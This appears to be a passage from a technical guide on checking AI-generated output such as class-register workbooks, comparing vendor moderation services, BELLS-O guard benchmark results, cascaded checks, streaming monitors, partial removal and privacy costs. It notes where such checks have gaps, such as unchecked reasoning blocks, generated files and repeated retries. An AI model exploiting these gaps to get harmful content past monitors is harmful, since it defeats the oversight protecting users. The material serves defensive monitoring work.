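| Mistral | August 2026 | Text | Not stated | The developer's application for scores, the service for blocked requests |

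OpenAI can return a reply together with scores for both the request and the reply. The scores cover the inputs a model sends to its tools, but not the tools' names or descriptions. If the model builds the register by sending a program to a tool, the service would presumably score the program's text, but not necessarily the finished workbook.

Amazon's filters block content automatically and show the user a message that the developer has written. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters that check prompts and responses, but not the blocks in which a model writes out its reasoning. Developers can also use the filters without calling a model, according to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), and AWS's *apply_guardrail* lists PNG and JPEG as image formats. A developer could therefore extract a workbook's text, render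 its charts as images and submit both. Image-generation models don't support guardrails, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, so the developer would also have to submit the images those models generate separately.

Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes two tools. The Moderation API scores any text and leaves the decision to the developer. Custom guardrails, which Mistral recommends, block a request automatically but check only the input, so a developer who uses them alone has no check on what the model writes. One of Mistral's categories is personal information, including full names, so an ordinary class register might get a high score. A school would probably have to ignore that category.

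None of these guides mentions workbooks or documents that a model generates. The companies may still check such files in their own chat products, but a guide for outside developers wouldn't need to describe those checks.

For BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues tested the text service in Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which charges per text record of up to 1,000 characters. They also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, by instructing it to act as a guard. The tests don't show whether either company checks generated office files.

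### Recall, delay and cost in BELLS-O

The output test in BELLS-O has 1,300 question-answer pairs, 1,000 of them harmful. The table gives results for nine of the 23 systems that Waibl and colleagues ran on it, with costs scaled to a million outputs of similar length. Figures in brackets are for guards that process many outputs in one batch.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Delay | Cost per million outputs |
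|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $14 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $86 ($11) |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $950 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $243 ($3) |
| Lakera Guard | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1% | 0.0% | 2.13 s | $810 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 s | $100 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 s | Free |
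| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 s | $29 |

The test has only 300 harmless answers, so a guard that flags none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%, the top of the 95% interval. In a service with 999,000 harmless outputs, that would be about 13,000 false alarms. The harmless questions are also everyday ones, chosen to be clearly harmless, so the rate could be higher on less clear-cut questions.

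Recall varied with the type of harm. Averaged over all 23 systems, it was 95.3% for physical harm and 93.4% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but 77.9% for manipulation such as scams and 71.5% for a category that includes plagiarism and spam. OpenAI's service detected 93% of the answers about physical harm and 32% of those about manipulation. Some of these misses reflect different policies. OpenAI's categories don't include plagiarism, for example, so its service isn't designed to flag an essay written to help someone cheat. Microsoft's text service, which Waibl and colleagues tested once and only on requests, had a similar split, with 90% recall for hate speech and 7% for cyberattacks.

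The output test has no category for an insult like the one in Daniel's note. The researchers left out hate speech because hate speech prompts are mostly statements, and a model's reply tends to agree with them without adding new harmful information.

They describe the test items as text and mention no tables, programs or files. Structure appears only in a separate test on requests, some of which they wrapped in JSON, XML or Markdown. The median system flagged 46% of the harmless requests wrapped this way, but at most 2.3% of those in most other disguises. The wrappers could also contain instructions to ignore safety training, so format alone may not explain the false alarms. GPT-5 mini flagged only 1% of the same harmless requests and detected 93% of the harmful ones, so a guard can handle this kind of wrapper.

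### A routing order

Few outputs need every check. A service can run the cheap ones first and use the results to decide what else it needs to do. For the class 7B workbook, the steps would be:

1. **Identify the format.** The service examines the file's contents, because a file's name can be wrong. One reply can also contain prose, a program and a drawing inside a web page, so the service separates these parts. It sends anything it can't identify to a slower check or withholds it.
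2. **Extract the text.** This includes cell notes, hidden sheets, comments in macros and addresses behind links. A text guard can already find "dimwit" at this point.
3. **Convert it.** The service puts tables and simple commands into a canonical form, with headers repeated, so that the guard receives "Good at" together with "Nothing".
4. **Render or run it, if necessary.** The workbook has a chart and a macro, so the service draws one and runs the other on an isolated machine. A plain list would skip this step.
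5. **Look up the addresses.** This comes after step 4 because running a program can reveal addresses that its text doesn't contain.
6. **Decide.** The service considers all the results together with the user's request, then delivers exactly the copy that it checked.

The process can end early if step 2 finds a clear violation. The chart and the macro still need checking if it finds no violation.

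Skipping step 4 where possible saves a lot of machine time. If rendering takes two seconds and 5% of a million outputs need it, the service would spend about 28 hours on rendering, compared with 556 hours if it rendered everything.

Some checks will return no verdict. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer for about 91 of the 1,300 outputs, and Waibl and colleagues excluded those from its scores. A live service must still decide whether to release such outputs. OpenAI may return an error instead of scores, and an application that treats a missing score as zero would release unchecked output. Mistral's custom guardrails have a setting that blocks a request if the moderation fails. For output, a service could repeat the check or use a different guard before blocking anything.

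### One million outputs

Suppose a service produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its first check has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 900 harmful outputs and 9,990 harmless ones. A second check, with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 2%, examines only the flagged outputs. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it also flags 855 of the harmful outputs and about 200 of the harmless ones.

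The table compares this cascade with three alternatives. The third row uses a lower threshold for the first check, which is assumed to give it 98% recall and a 10% false-positive rate.

| Arrangement | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| First check, then second | 855 | About 200 | 81% |
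| First check with a lower threshold, then second | 931 | About 2,000 | 32% |
| Both checks on everything, either can block | 995 | About 29,800 | 3% |

The basic cascade misses 145 harmful outputs, and 100 of those never reach the second check. Improving the second check can't catch those 100, so the first check should have a low threshold for flagging outputs, as in Anthropic's cascade.

A cascade also makes an expensive second check affordable. At BELLS-O prices, running GPT-5.2 on all one million outputs would cost $950. Running Qwen3Guard in batches on all the outputs and GPT-5.2 on the 10,890 flagged ones would cost about $22.

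The figure of 200 false alarms is right only if the two checks make mistakes independently, and two guards trained on similar data may not. Both might misread a security lesson, for instance. If the second check repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 3,000 harmless outputs would still be flagged, and only 22% of the final flags would be correct. The service can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same harmless outputs. A text guard and a check on the rendered picture probably overlap less than two text guards, but nobody appears to have measured this for structured output.

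Several checks may each be able to block a workbook, and their false alarms add up, as they do across the pieces of a long table. If five independent checks each have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the combined rate is $1-0.995^5$, or about 2.5%. If all 999,000 harmless outputs went through all five checks, the service would block about 24,700 of them. To keep the combined rate at 0.5%, each check would need a rate of about 0.1%. Routing helps because a plain reply goes through only one or two checks, but people who ask for workbooks still get most of the false alarms.

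Requiring two of the five checks to agree would remove most of these errors, but it would also let real harm through. An address lookup and a text guard detect different things, so only one of them would flag a scam link in a polite sentence. It makes more sense to follow each check with a second one that reviews its flags for the same problem. If the second check has a false-positive rate of 2% and its errors are independent of the first's, the 24,700 false alarms fall to about 500.

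### Stopping text midway

Most chatbots display a reply as the model writes it. A check that waits for the end either delays the whole reply or lets the user read harmful text before the service can withdraw it. Two recent systems check the text while the model is still writing.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each sentence in a buffer until a guard model with 4 billion parameters approves it. The guard reads the request and everything written so far while the main model writes the next sentence. To train the guard, the researchers cut labelled replies off after different sentences, taking more examples from around the point where a reply first becomes harmful. This training raised the share of harmful replies that the guard caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on one test set.

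Across five test sets, the guard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences. It also stopped 7.4% of harmless replies at some point. At that rate, a service with 999,000 harmless outputs would interrupt about 74,000 of them. The test sets include harmless replies on sensitive subjects, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

Checking each piece of a reply while the model writes the next adds little delay. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, the average reply had 16 pieces of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. A model writing 80 tokens per second takes 125 milliseconds to write a piece, so every check except the last finishes before the next piece is ready, and the total delay is 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for each check would add 576 milliseconds.

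Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference*, check every token instead. They trained their monitor on FineHarm, a collection of about 29,000 prompts and replies with a label for each word. The monitor gives each token $j$ a score $c_j$ and stops the reply at the first token $i$ for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i}\mathbf{1}\left[c_j \geq \theta\right] \geq k$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold for counting a token as harmful, and $k$ is the number of such tokens that triggers a stop. As $k$ rose to 10, the share of stopped replies that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%.

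The monitor read an average of 18% of a harmful reply before stopping it. Its largest version, with 7 billion parameters, had a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies) of 97.5. An ordinary classifier of the same size, trained only on complete replies, scored 92.8 on complete replies but 78.6 when it classified them token by token. Running an ordinary classifier repeatedly on unfinished text may therefore work poorly.

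The word labels in FineHarm are approximate. A language model labelled each sentence, and software then marked all the nouns, verbs and other content words in the harmful sentences as harmful. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful replies answer harmless prompts, so the results hardly cover the teacher's situation, in which nobody asked for an insult.

### Streaming tables, drawings and files

Both systems were developed for text, and a table doesn't divide into sentences. Yu and colleagues split replies at punctuation marks. If only full stops and similar marks count, the 400-row register in CSV form has no breaks, and the buffer would hold all 24,000 tokens. At 80 tokens per second, the teacher would see nothing for five minutes. If commas also count, the guard would run about 4,800 times, once for each cell. The service could instead run the guard after every eight rows, which would take 50 runs,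 and repeat the header each time.

Counting harmful tokens is also difficult in a table. If the only harmful word is "dimwit" and the tokeniser treats it as one token, any $k$ above 1 will miss it. But a low $k$ can block long output that is harmless. If the monitor wrongly flags one token in 10,000, a 24,000-token register would collect 2.4 false flags on average, enough to stop most such registers when $k$ is 1 or 2. The monitor that Li and colleagues trained also had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so this register would have to be split.

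Files and drawings are even harder to check while they are being generated, because their rendered form may not exist until the end. A workbook is a zip package with its index at the end, so a spreadsheet program normally can't open half of one. A browser may be able to draw part of an unfinished SVG file, but the last two lines could add the detail that makes the drawing objectionable.

The service can check the source as the model writes it and the rendered form when the file is complete. It can stop early if it finds "dimwit" in the source, and otherwise hold the workbook back until the remaining steps are done. The accompanying chat message can appear immediately. A few seconds' wait for a file probably bothers people less than a pause mid-sentence. Live previews of web pages are harder to handle because the user watches the page take shape. The service can delay the preview or check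 it at intervals, but each extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

### Blocking a file or removing one part

Blocking a 400-row register seems excessive if its only problem is one rude note. The service can delete the note and deliver the rest. If the note was flagged by mistake, the teacher loses only that note instead of the entire register.

Removal works best when nothing else depends on the removed part. A note, a comment in a program and an external image are usually safe to delete. But deleting a pupil's row changes the class totals, and deleting a line of code can break a program or change what it does. AWS can mask personal information in replies, which is useful in a summary of phone calls but would ruin a class register by hiding the pupils' names.

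The service also has to check the file again after removing something. If it deletes the key defining red as "lazy" but leaves Daniel's name in red, the teacher may still guess the meaning. The service should tell the teacher what it removed. Otherwise, a blank cell could look like missing data, and the school might keep an inaccurate record.

Blocking the whole file is better than removing part of it when the user openly asked for something harmful. Instructions for a crime may still be useful with one step missing, and a program may still do damage without its most suspicious line.

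A third option is to ask the model to write the file again. This suits the teacher, because a second attempt will probably contain no insult. But retries also give someone who wants harmful content more chances to get past the checks. The basic cascade above misses 14.5% of harmful outputs. If every attempt were harmful and the misses were independent, at least one of five attempts would get through 54% of the time. The service should therefore limit retries, especially when the request itself looks harmful.

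### The privacy cost of scanning documents

The register lists children's names, absences and allergies. To check it thoroughly, the service has to read all of this, and any hidden sheets and notes the teacher may have forgotten. The service may also send the data to other companies, such as a moderation supplier or the operator of a database of malicious addresses.

Running the checks on the service's own machines avoids some of this sharing. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, two of the guards with the highest recall in BELLS-O, can run this way. The service can also keep its own copy of an address database, although the copy will be slightly out of date. Storing only the verdict and score, not the document, limits the damage if somebody breaks into the logs, but makes it harder to investigate a complaint about a wrong decision.

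Human review exposes users' documents the most. If people reviewed everything that the first check in the example flagged, they would read 9,990 harmless documents. Running the second check before human review would reduce that to about 200, but reviewers would never see the 45 harmful outputs that the second check wrongly cleared.

Privacy also limits how long a service should keep checking. Scanning the register each time the teacher saves it would catch an insult that appears only after an edit, but it would also mean monitoring everything the teacher types. Checking only what the model wrote or changed exposes less of the teacher's own material. But if the model only puts 17 in Daniel's row, the service also has to look up 17 in the comment bank.
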